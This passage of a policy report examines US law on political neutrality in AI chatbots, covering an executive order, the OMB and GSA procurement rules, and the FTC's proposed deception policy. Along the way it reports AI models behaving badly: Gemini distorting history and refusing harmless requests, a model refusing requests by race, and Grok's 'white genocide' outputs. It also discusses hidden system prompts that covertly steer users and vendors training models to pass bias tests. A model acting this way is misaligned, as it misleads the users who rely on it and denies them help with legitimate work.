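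Later cases have raised the issue in other settings. xAI argued that a Minnesota ban on AI tools for making fake nude images violated the First Amendment, and the Justice Department backed the company (Klasfeld 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). On September 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the decision mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. In a suit against OpenAI, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

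None of these disputes closely resembles a challenge to a neutrality law. A court could hold a company liable for helping a gunman, or uphold a ban on fake nude images, without deciding whether Congress may regulate the political balance of a chatbot's answers.

### Testing a sample statute

Suppose Congress passes a law with one operative sentence: "A developer whose model has more than 50 million monthly users in the United States shall ensure that the model's answers do not favour one political viewpoint over another." Texas used the same threshold in its law on social media platforms. A developer sues before the federal law takes effect.

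The developer would first argue, probably correctly, that the law is content-based, because the duty applies to answers about rent caps but not recipes. Showing that the law is viewpoint-based would be harder, since its words treat left and right alike. But judges may look at motive. Sunstein would treat a content-based law as viewpoint-based if legislators passed it to suppress one side's opinions, so speeches about "woke" or "MAGA" chatbots could become evidence against the law. A court wouldn't need to examine motive if Congress barred models from promoting critical race theory, because the law's text would itself be viewpoint-based.

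The next question is whose speech the law burdens. The table applies each scholar's reasoning to the statute.

| Position | Whose rights are at stake | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barthold | The developer as editor, and users as readers | Strict scrutiny | The law fails |
| Volokh, Lemley and Henderson | Mainly users, and often the developer too | Strict scrutiny | The law probably fails |
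| Sunstein | Mainly users as readers | Strict scrutiny, or near-certain defeat if the motive was partisan | The law probably fails |
| Salib | Users, with weaker protection | Intermediate scrutiny or less | Uncertain |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Usually nobody | A rational link to a legitimate aim | The law probably survives |

On Salib's view, the result depends on what Congress says the law is for. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court rejected the goal of rebalancing speech even under intermediate scrutiny, but the speech in that case belonged to the platforms. A court that thought a model's answers were nobody's speech could decide that *Moody* doesn't apply. Congress would still have to show a real harm, and the developer's lawyers would point out that Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from chatbots' ordinary slant.

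Congress could limit the rule to deliberate steering, which did change people's views in the same experiment. But a developer that deliberately steers its model has made the kind of human choice that Barrett was looking for. Even Atkinson and colleagues accept that an answer may count as speech when the developer directs the model to produce it. So the rule with the best policy case also gives the developer its strongest claim to be a speaker. The developer would have a weaker claim against a rule on accidental slant, but there is less evidence that such a rule would prevent any harm.

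A narrower statute might require only that a model help users equally well whichever side they ask it to argue. This would be easier to defend because the users choose the message. The developer could still cite *303 Creative* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, since writing a leaflet to order is fairly similar to designing a website to order. That objection would be less convincing from a company such as Anthropic, which already says it wants Claude to help both sides equally. It would be strongest from a developer that openly sold a partisan model, because it could identify exactly which message the law would force it to change.

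## What does the United States government demand of the models it buys?

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The contract clause that the government's main purchasing agency put into force in October 2026 requires much less. No agency appears to have publicly refused or ended a contract because a model was politically slanted.

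### Why a buyer has more freedom

A federal housing office that orders a pamphlet on rent law can tell the writer what to put in it. The writer can't complain of censorship, because the pamphlet is the government's own message and the writer remains free to publish a different one. A chatbot on the office's website is similar. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court used this kind of reasoning to let the government bar the family planning projects it funded from counseling patients about abortion.

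But the government can't use its money to control what a company tells everyone else. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule affected what they said outside the programme the government was funding. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from retaliation for their opinions. The case involved a Kansas rubbish haulier who lost the county's business after criticising county officials. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that a 2026 ruling for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic could nevertheless make contractors more careful about airing disagreements.

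A neutrality condition is therefore easiest to defend if it covers only the version of a model that officials use. The order is broader. It allows agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" its principles, and a developer often sells much the same model to all its customers. A company that had to retrain its public model to keep a federal contract could argue that the government was buying control over its private speech. That argument would be much weaker if the company only had to write a separate system prompt for federal users.

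### What the order forbids

The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

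The order says DEI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often people of each race or sex appear, and discriminating on either ground. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. American conservatives associate all of these concepts with the left. The general ban on partisan judgements would also cover a right-wing slant, but the order has no similar list of right-wing concepts.

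The list also mixes faults in a model with subjects it may need to discuss. Any honest model should avoid distorting facts, but psychologists study unconscious bias, and a model can't summarise their research without using the concept. If officials treated every use of that concept as a violation, the neutrality principle would contradict the truth-seeking principle. They could avoid this by letting a model explain these ideas but not push them on users who haven't asked.

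### The incidents behind it

The order cites three incidents without naming any company. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. This matches what Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. He added that Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

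Google's explanation shows why a rule about intent might not be enough. The company deliberately tuned Gemini for diversity but apparently didn't mean for it to misrepresent history. Under a ban on intentional bias, Google could have argued that the historical errors were accidental, but they would still have violated a requirement of historical accuracy. The order may not apply to image generators, though, because it defines a large language model as one that produces natural-language responses.

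In another incident, a model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when the request named other races. That is a clear failure on paired prompts, since only the race differs. In the remaining incident, a model answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This is weaker evidence, because one answer to such a contrived question reveals little about how the model usually behaves.

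### Judgements that the user asks for or can see

The order bans intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The exception for prompted judgements covers ordinary requests for advocacy. For example, the model can write the best case against a rent cap if a federal employee asks for it.

The second half encourages disclosure. The order directs the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example by publishing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluation results. A developer that wrote "favour tenants" into its system prompt and showed the prompt to every user would be intentionally encoding a partisan judgement, but the exception seems to allow this. The developer would still have to satisfy the requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which has no such exception.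 It could argue that open favouritism isn't manipulation, but it could hardly call the model neutral.

The order tells agencies to enforce the principles by including them as contract terms. Before ending a contract over a violation, an agency must give the vendor reasonable time to fix the problem. If it then ends the contract, it must charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The order creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can sue the government for failing to apply it.

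### What vendors must hand over

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies their instructions for applying the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and this memorandum, M-26-04, dates from December 11, 2025. It requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

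- the acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the model's training, risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox

Most frontier developers already publish the first three for their commercial customers. None of the four requires a vendor to prove that its model is neutral.

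An agency that wants more assurance can ask for more detailed disclosures, and the memorandum suggests that chatbots serving the public may need them. The agency can request the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, including tests that use paired political prompts. Vendors that resell someone else's model may have to disclose any filters or instructions they added. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights when practical.

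The memorandum leaves agencies some discretion about which principle matters most. For example, truth-seeking is likely to matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Vought describes termination as a response to a vendor that "refuses to take corrective action" after an agency identifies a violation, so a slanted answer doesn't end a contract by itself. Agencies should also state in the contract that the requirements are "material" to eligibility and payment. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly deceive it about something material to payment. A vendor that hid a failed bias test might therefore owe those damages as well as lose the contract.

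The requirements do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. By statute, these are mainly systems for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified information. A chatbot that helps Pentagon staff with payroll would normally still have to comply. The memorandum expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director extends it. The executive order has no expiry date.

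### Who checks the vendors?

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, supports the aim of unbiased government AI but argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that the memorandum provides few means of achieving it. She objects that vendors evaluate their own models, so a company can choose tests on which its model does well or train the model to pass them. The memorandum also sets no minimum level of detail for model cards. xAI's card for Grok 4.1, for instance, did not contain the word "bias".

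This criticism is mostly right. Even a careful developer has to make choices that affect its score, such as which system prompt to use. Hickok acknowledges that an earlier OMB memorandum requires independent evaluation of the AI that agencies acquire. Vought's memorandum complements that one, so the requirement may still apply, but an agency that read only the newer document wouldn't know about it.

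Hickok also objects that reports of bad answers usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. That is true of the feedback channel vendors must provide, but agencies must also set up a process for their own staff to report violations, which partly answers the objection. Members of the public who get a slanted answer from a federal chatbot have no equivalent process.

Existing contracts are a bigger gap. Agencies have to add the new terms to them only "to the extent practicable", and before using an option to extend the contract. The government had made deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI by the time the memorandum appeared. xAI's 18-month agreement, signed in September 2025, offered Grok for 42 cents per agency. Hickok wants agencies to review every such contract immediately and suspend any vendor that cannot comply.

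### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, so its standard terms apply across much of the government. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft clause on AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (552.239-7001), which repeated the order's two principles and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet them. But the draft left out the order's exception for judgements that users request or can readily see. Under the draft, a vendor that openly disclosed its model's leanings would have satisfied that part of the order but could have broken its contract.

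Beyond neutrality, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and it forbade the system to refuse a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA published the draft soon after the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes".

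A model that declined to write campaign leaflets for anyone would be neutral between the tenants and the landlords but would still violate the clause against refusals. A vendor would have had to switch off the filters and system prompt instructions that enforced its own policies, but it could have left refusals that came from training, because the draft didn't require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Officials would have had trouble checking compliance, since outsiders usually can't tell whether a refusal came from training, a filter or the system prompt.

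In its next draft, published for comment on June 17, GSA dropped the refusal rule and narrowed the licence. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that, under this draft, the government could use a model only within the scope of each contract and only with the features the vendor sells commercially. The three lawyers had identified the licence and the refusal rule as among the biggest practical problems for contractors whose AI suppliers build in safeguards.

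The June draft was stricter on neutrality, however. It dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" that a model complied. It no longer named DEI as an example of dogma, and instead listed ways a vendor might introduce ideological content, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

Many contractors can't ensure that a model is neutral, because they sell or build on models that other companies trained. The data company Palantir called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, told GSA that such contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Even the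 original developer would struggle to meet an absolute duty, since there is no agreed, complete test of neutrality.

GSA announced the final text on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, and so has the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Will does not mention a return of the refusal rule or the broad licence.

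| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | "Ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological dogma | Ban, with DEI as the example | Ban, with no example | No express ban |
| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but GSA must reveal a benchmark if it penalises a vendor for bias | Right to test remains |
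| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no stated cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets | At most 25% of the affected order |

### Secret tests

Every version of the clause has given the government the right to test models. Under the final version, officials may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor they choose. In March, GSA planned to test models as government users see them, without having to reveal its questions or methods.

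Keeping benchmarks secret stops developers from training their models to pass them, and independent tests would address Hickok's complaint about vendors that evaluate themselves. But a vendor can't contest a result without knowing how officials produced it. If a housing office's benchmark had 80 questions about the harms of rent caps and 20 about the benefits, an accurate model could look like an opponent of caps. The June draft offered a sensible compromise by keeping benchmarks secret until GSA relied on one to punish a vendor.

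What counts as "unsolicited ideological content" is also unclear. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes three experts on the final text. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike as ideological. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the principles but called the requirement unworkable both technically and as a contract term. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks the clause is now less open to "political weaponization", but that an official could still use its vague wording to pressure a vendor.

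The power to suspend a model makes such pressure credible. Suppose the housing office places a $2 million order for a chatbot, then runs its benchmark and finds a left-wing slant. The office can stop using the chatbot that day. If it later terminates the order for cause, the vendor pays at most $500,000 of the removal costs. The vendor would probably worry more about losing the rest of the order and the chance of future ones.

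### Is the clause final, and has anyone enforced neutrality?

The clause is in force and overrides conflicting terms of service, but GSA has not yet written it permanently into its regulations. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own procurement rules for a whole category of contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts from which agencies order goods and services.

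The executive order still requires agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models, but GSA's softer final clause contains little of the neutrality principle. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality terms to comply with the order. The final clause still requires contractors to supply, on request, documents and testing methods connected with the "unbiased AI principles", though it no longer lists those principles.

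Enforcement has been much weaker than the order's language suggests. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok, writing in March 2026, found that the administration had imposed none. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" claims and outputs that appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. Kratsios agreed that antisemitic conspiracy theories would fall under the procurement restrictions, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok.

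There seem to be no public reports that an agency has refused a model or ended a contract on neutrality grounds since then, although an agency could pass over a slanted model without saying why. The government broke with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over the political slant of its answers.

Despite the lack of cases, the order may have led vendors to change their models to avoid trouble. The lack of cases also makes Grok an important test of whether officials will apply the order to a slant it doesn't mention. xAI's agreement is due to expire around March 2027. Under Vought's memorandum, agencies are to add the neutrality terms, where practicable, before using an option to extend it.

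## Has the United States moved to require neutrality of models sold to the public?

No federal law yet requires a chatbot sold to the public to be politically neutral. The government came closest on July 1, 2026, when the FTC proposed a policy statement. Under the statement, a company that secretly steers its model towards ideological ends could be breaking the law against deceptive business practices. The proposal goes well beyond Executive Order 14319, in which President Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate privately sold models.

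The FTC was acting on a later order, Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, as part of an effort to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. It directed the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful" outputs. The order separately calls for legislation to override state AI laws. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF take this as a sign that the order's drafters knew an FTC statement couldn't override state laws on its own.

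### How steering could count as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive acts or practices in commerce, and the FTC has applied the same three-part test for deception since the 1980s. There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decisions (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). The FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was actually fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledges in its comment on the proposed policy statement.

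The FTC had already used this test against AI companies. It accused DoNotPay of falsely advertising that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Workado of misrepresenting how accurately its tool detected AI-written text. Unlike those cases, which were about what a product could do, the new proposal concerns what the developer is trying to make the product do, a much less familiar basis for a deception case.

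The Commission argues that AI companies have advertised, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within technical and resource limits. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), it quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The Commission says people therefore trust chatbots with medical questions, money, relationships and homework. In its view, a company misleads these users if it trains its model to serve some other objective without telling them. Its example is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. The Commission would treat this as misleading whatever the company's reason, including compliance with a state law such as Colorado's.

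The main evidence on reliance is the Commission's statement that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. The Commission took this from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, but the column's headline makes a different claim, that 91% of users don't check facts. If every user checked one answer in ten, 90% of answers would go unchecked even though every user checked some. Both claims show that people rely on chatbots, but not what people believe about how companies train chatbots.

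Suppose a company sells a chatbot to voters in the town with the rent ballot and advertises it as "an honest guide that takes no side", but its hidden system prompt contains the instruction "favour tenants". The advertisement is a representation, a reasonable voter would believe it, and many voters would choose another guide if they knew about the instruction. The FTC would have a strong deception case, which it could prove without deciding whether rent caps work.

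Now suppose the company advertises only "your thinking partner", and its model leans towards tenants because of its training text. The case against the company mostly fails, because it promised nothing about politics and nobody chose the slant. A difficult situation in between might be one where the company told its raters to prefer answers that consider low-income renters, and published that guidance on a page few customers read.

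Under the FTC's rules for disclaimers, a company may pursue whatever objectives it likes if it tells users clearly enough, but a line in the terms of service is not sufficient. The further the objective departs from what users would otherwise expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the disclosure must be. This is stricter than the rule for federal contractors, who may be able to comply by publishing a system prompt. The FTC doesn't specify wording or placement, so the company with the published guidance can't know whether it has done enough.

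### Opposition from left and right

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The critics included the ACLU (2026), Free Press and EPIC (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026), as well as free-market groups that rarely agree with them about regulation, such as TechFreedom, the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the proposal "in full". It argued that a reasonable consumer would not expect a model advertised as useful and reliable to take overwhelmingly liberal positions.

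Some critics accept much of the proposal. One is Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to January 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5, that a company's motive is no defence, and that fine print doesn't cure a misleading advertisement. He also wants to keep the distinction between deliberate steering and hallucinations. He thinks a company can deceive people if its system is designed to do something materially different from what it told them. But he objects that the FTC presumes most of what it would have to prove.

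It first presumes that the companies made a promise. Sayyed regards slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, the vague boasting that ordinary consumers don't take seriously and the FTC normally ignores. When an advertisement doesn't plainly imply a claim, the FTC's 1983 policy on deception calls for outside evidence of how people understood it, such as a survey. The Commission cites no survey and attributes one implied promise to a whole industry. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the quoted advertisements promise different things. A company that sells "unfiltered answers" and one that sells a "safe" model are telling customers that they have made different choices.

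This is a serious gap, but the FTC could fill it. Before suing a particular company, it could show that company's advertisements to a few thousand people and ask what they thought the ads meant. Probably few would say they expected a secret instruction to help one side of a vote. Respondents might well say they expected the company to limit dangerous answers or make the model polite about religion. The FTC would then know which hidden objectives surprise people.

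In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), as quoted by CyberScoop, Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer doubt that the FTC could prove deception when most language models already carry disclosure statements. Their point about expectations is weaker than Sayyed's, because a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes warns users about errors but not about a slant the company intended.

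### Accuracy without a yardstick

The proposal's title refers to the "suppression of accuracy", which implies that there was accuracy to suppress. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that accuracy has no clear meaning for a whole language model, which has no neutral baseline to return to. Sayyed similarly argues that although a model can get a date wrong, ordinary requests such as those for marriage advice or a persuasive essay can have many good answers, and the FTC has no way to identify the best one.

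The FTC anticipated part of this. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes the agency acknowledging that users may expect a chatbot to balance "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives", and that some users want deliberately inaccurate output for entertainment. So the FTC can reply that it doesn't need to measure a model's overall accuracy, only to ask whether the company added an objective that users didn't know about and wouldn't have expected.

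That reply works for "favour tenants" but doesn't help much with ordinary post-training, in which a developer pursues dozens of objectives at once and mentions few of them in its advertisements. The Commission concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". The only conduct it clearly places on the wrong side is forcing a system to put a single ideological objective above everything else. Hardly any commercial model would fit that description, because such a model would be useless for tasks like writing code or planning dinner. Developers therefore have to guess whether anything milder counts as bias.

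### Newspapers and encyclopedias

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say that nobody would mistake the same policy for consumer protection if it were applied to newspapers. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that readers rely on the promise. A newspaper that puts an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy would therefore have to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

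In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for using the slogan "Fair and Balanced". According to *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), the chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because the FTC could not have judged the slogan without judging the news itself. The comments also quote the 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana*, which promised accuracy and "scholarly impartiality" in much stronger terms than any chatbot company uses. The FTC has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods, but has never policed encyclopedias for objectivity.

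One possible answer is that chatbot users can't see the chatbot's instructions, whereas newspaper readers usually know the paper's politics. Szóka and colleagues accept that hidden influence can matter. They think the FTC may have a case if a chatbot's product recommendation depends on a payment the company hasn't disclosed. They distinguish this from political answers because recommending a product for money is commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less.

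They also argue that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". That is right about a claim like "Fair and Balanced", but not about every claim a developer might make. If a company advertises that its chatbot has no political instructions, an investigator can check the system prompt without reading any of the chatbot's answers about politics. One of their own examples, *FTC v. Agora Financial*, supports this approach. The court would not rule on whether scientific evidence supported the medical claims in a book on diabetes, but it found two misrepresentations in the book's advertising that the FTC could act on. Sayyed recommends limiting the policy in roughly this way, to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to or avoided certain data.

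The disclaimers raise a separate speech problem. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government has some freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Making a company disclose that its prompt contains a certain line could fit that description, but making it announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy is harder to justify, because the company may sincerely believe that its guidance makes the answers more accurate. The FTC could largely avoid this problem by promising that a plain factual description is enough, as Sayyed suggests, but the draft contains no such promise.

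### Whose ideology?

The Commission's examples of bad steering all involve causes associated with the left, such as "equity" and historical injustice. CyberScoop counted more than half a dozen references to Anthropic in the footnotes, many framed as examples of ideological bias. The claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts rests mainly on a Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Sayyed considers this thin support from an agency that demands evidence from advertisers. The Commission mentions Grok only in a quotation from its advertising, although Elon Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when Grok's answers upset him. Grok's "white genocide" episode is also a much better documented example of a chatbot departing from what its users asked for.

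The FTC's defenders can point out that the rule has no political direction. A company that hides a right-wing objective deceives its customers just as much, and the FTC could open a case about Grok under the same reasoning. But the draft's exceptions make this defence harder to accept. In another footnote, the Commission exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Sayyed thinks these exceptions may be sensible policy, but notes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they wanted. The FTC could try to show with evidence that people expect such refusals. If they don't, the FTC is excusing some hidden objectives because it approves of them.

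Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked the FTC to protect work that stops models from discriminating by race, religion or sex. Such an exception would reassure developers, but it would also require the FTC to distinguish work that prevents discrimination from work that is ideological.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say they would object just as much if the politics were reversed. A later Commission could declare that a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety suppressed accuracy, and demand changes on the same theory.

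### Can a policy statement do this?

An agency can use a policy statement to explain how it reads the law, but not to create new duties. The three groups cite the FCC, which adopted a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and tried in 2008 to enforce its principles against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, explaining that "policy statements are just that—statements of policy."

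The FTC is in a better position than the FCC was, because Section 5 gives it statutory authority to act against companies that deceive people. Even the three groups accept that the FTC may announce its theory and test it in court. The statement would carry little weight there, since the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. The weakest part of the proposal is its claim to override state laws, which a nonbinding document can't do by itself.

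Sayyed says the FTC can make a binding rule only through the slower procedure that Congress set out, with advance notice, hearings and court review. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think even that procedure wouldn't work, because Congress never gave the FTC power to set standards for AI systems' output. Sayyed probably has the better argument about a rule aimed at false advertising, but the groups have the better argument about a general standard of accuracy for answers.

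The commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the proposal as moving to comment processing on July 31. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The delay doesn't prevent the FTC from suing, because any power it has here comes from Section 5, not the statement.

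### Legislation and informal pressure

The White House also asked Congress to act in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of March 20, 2026. It declared that AI "should not be used to silence or censor lawful expression or dissent". Read broadly, that could support a law against developers whose models refuse conservative requests. But the White House also called for Americans to have a remedy when federal agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate what information those platforms provide. A developer could use such a remedy against the FTC's policy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF consider only the proposed remedy legally sound, because it limits the government.

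Neither Congress nor any state appears to have enacted a general ban on viewpoint discrimination by AI models. A legislature could base one on Texas's 2021 social media law, but it would have to account for the ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

Officials can also press developers without a new law. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI over ChatGPT's ranking of presidents on antisemitism. He relied on a theory of consumer deception, much as the FTC did a year later. His case would be weak under the FTC's test, because OpenAI would have needed to make a claim that the ranking showed to be false. The FTC similarly warned Apple News in February 2026 that the app's selection of stories could deceive users, according to the Cato Institute's *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request*.

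Such warnings can change what a company publishes even if no court would uphold them, because editing a system prompt costs almost nothing compared with an investigation. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban anything, but the distributors knew it could recommend prosecution, and the Court held that the practice was unconstitutional censorship.

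An attorney general may criticise a chatbot in public and may investigate a company that seems to have lied in its advertisements. Those powers make it fairly easy to defend a letter asking a company to explain how its system prompt treats election candidates. A letter that declares one political answer wrong and mentions penalties is harder to defend, because the company can avoid the threatened penalties by changing the answer.

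In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act, named after "jawboning", the use of official pressure to make private companies do what the government could not order. The bill recognises that providers of AI systems that generate speech "have a right to independent editorial judgment", and it would allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce them into adding, altering or removing what their models write. As the three groups describe it, the bill covers only federal officials, so it would not help a company that received a letter from a state attorney general.

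## Do laws against discriminatory outcomes conflict with neutrality?

Laws against discriminatory outcomes can conflict with neutrality, but they don't always make a model less neutral or less accurate. Leaving a hiring tool's scores alone isn't neutral if it scores one group unfairly, but forcing equal results makes the tool less accurate if the scores are already right. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the law Colorado passed in 2024 the broadest state AI law so far. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it, arguing that it imposed ideology. The state repealed it before it took effect, and no court has ruled on their claims.

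### A hiring tool

Suppose a company uses an AI model to screen 100 job applications from group A and 100 from group B. The model passes 60 from group A and 30 from group B, although nobody instructed it to consider group membership.

American employment law can treat this gap as illegal even if nobody intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company, and Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into statute in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such rules low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue employers.

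The applicants would start by proving the gap. Under 1978 federal guidelines, it is a warning sign if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's, and here it is half. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times. The company could then defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. Even then, the applicants could win by showing that the company refused to adopt a method that would serve it as well with a smaller gap. So the rule doesn't require equal pass rates, and a company with a good enough justification can keep passing 60 from one group and 30 from the other.

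Often the best fix is to drop a bad criterion. Perhaps the tool gives points for an unbroken work history, which has no bearing on this job, and more Bs have taken time off to care for relatives. Ignoring those breaks would narrow the gap and probably improve accuracy. Adding points to every B's score is different, because since 1991 federal law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, because of race, sex, religion or national origin.

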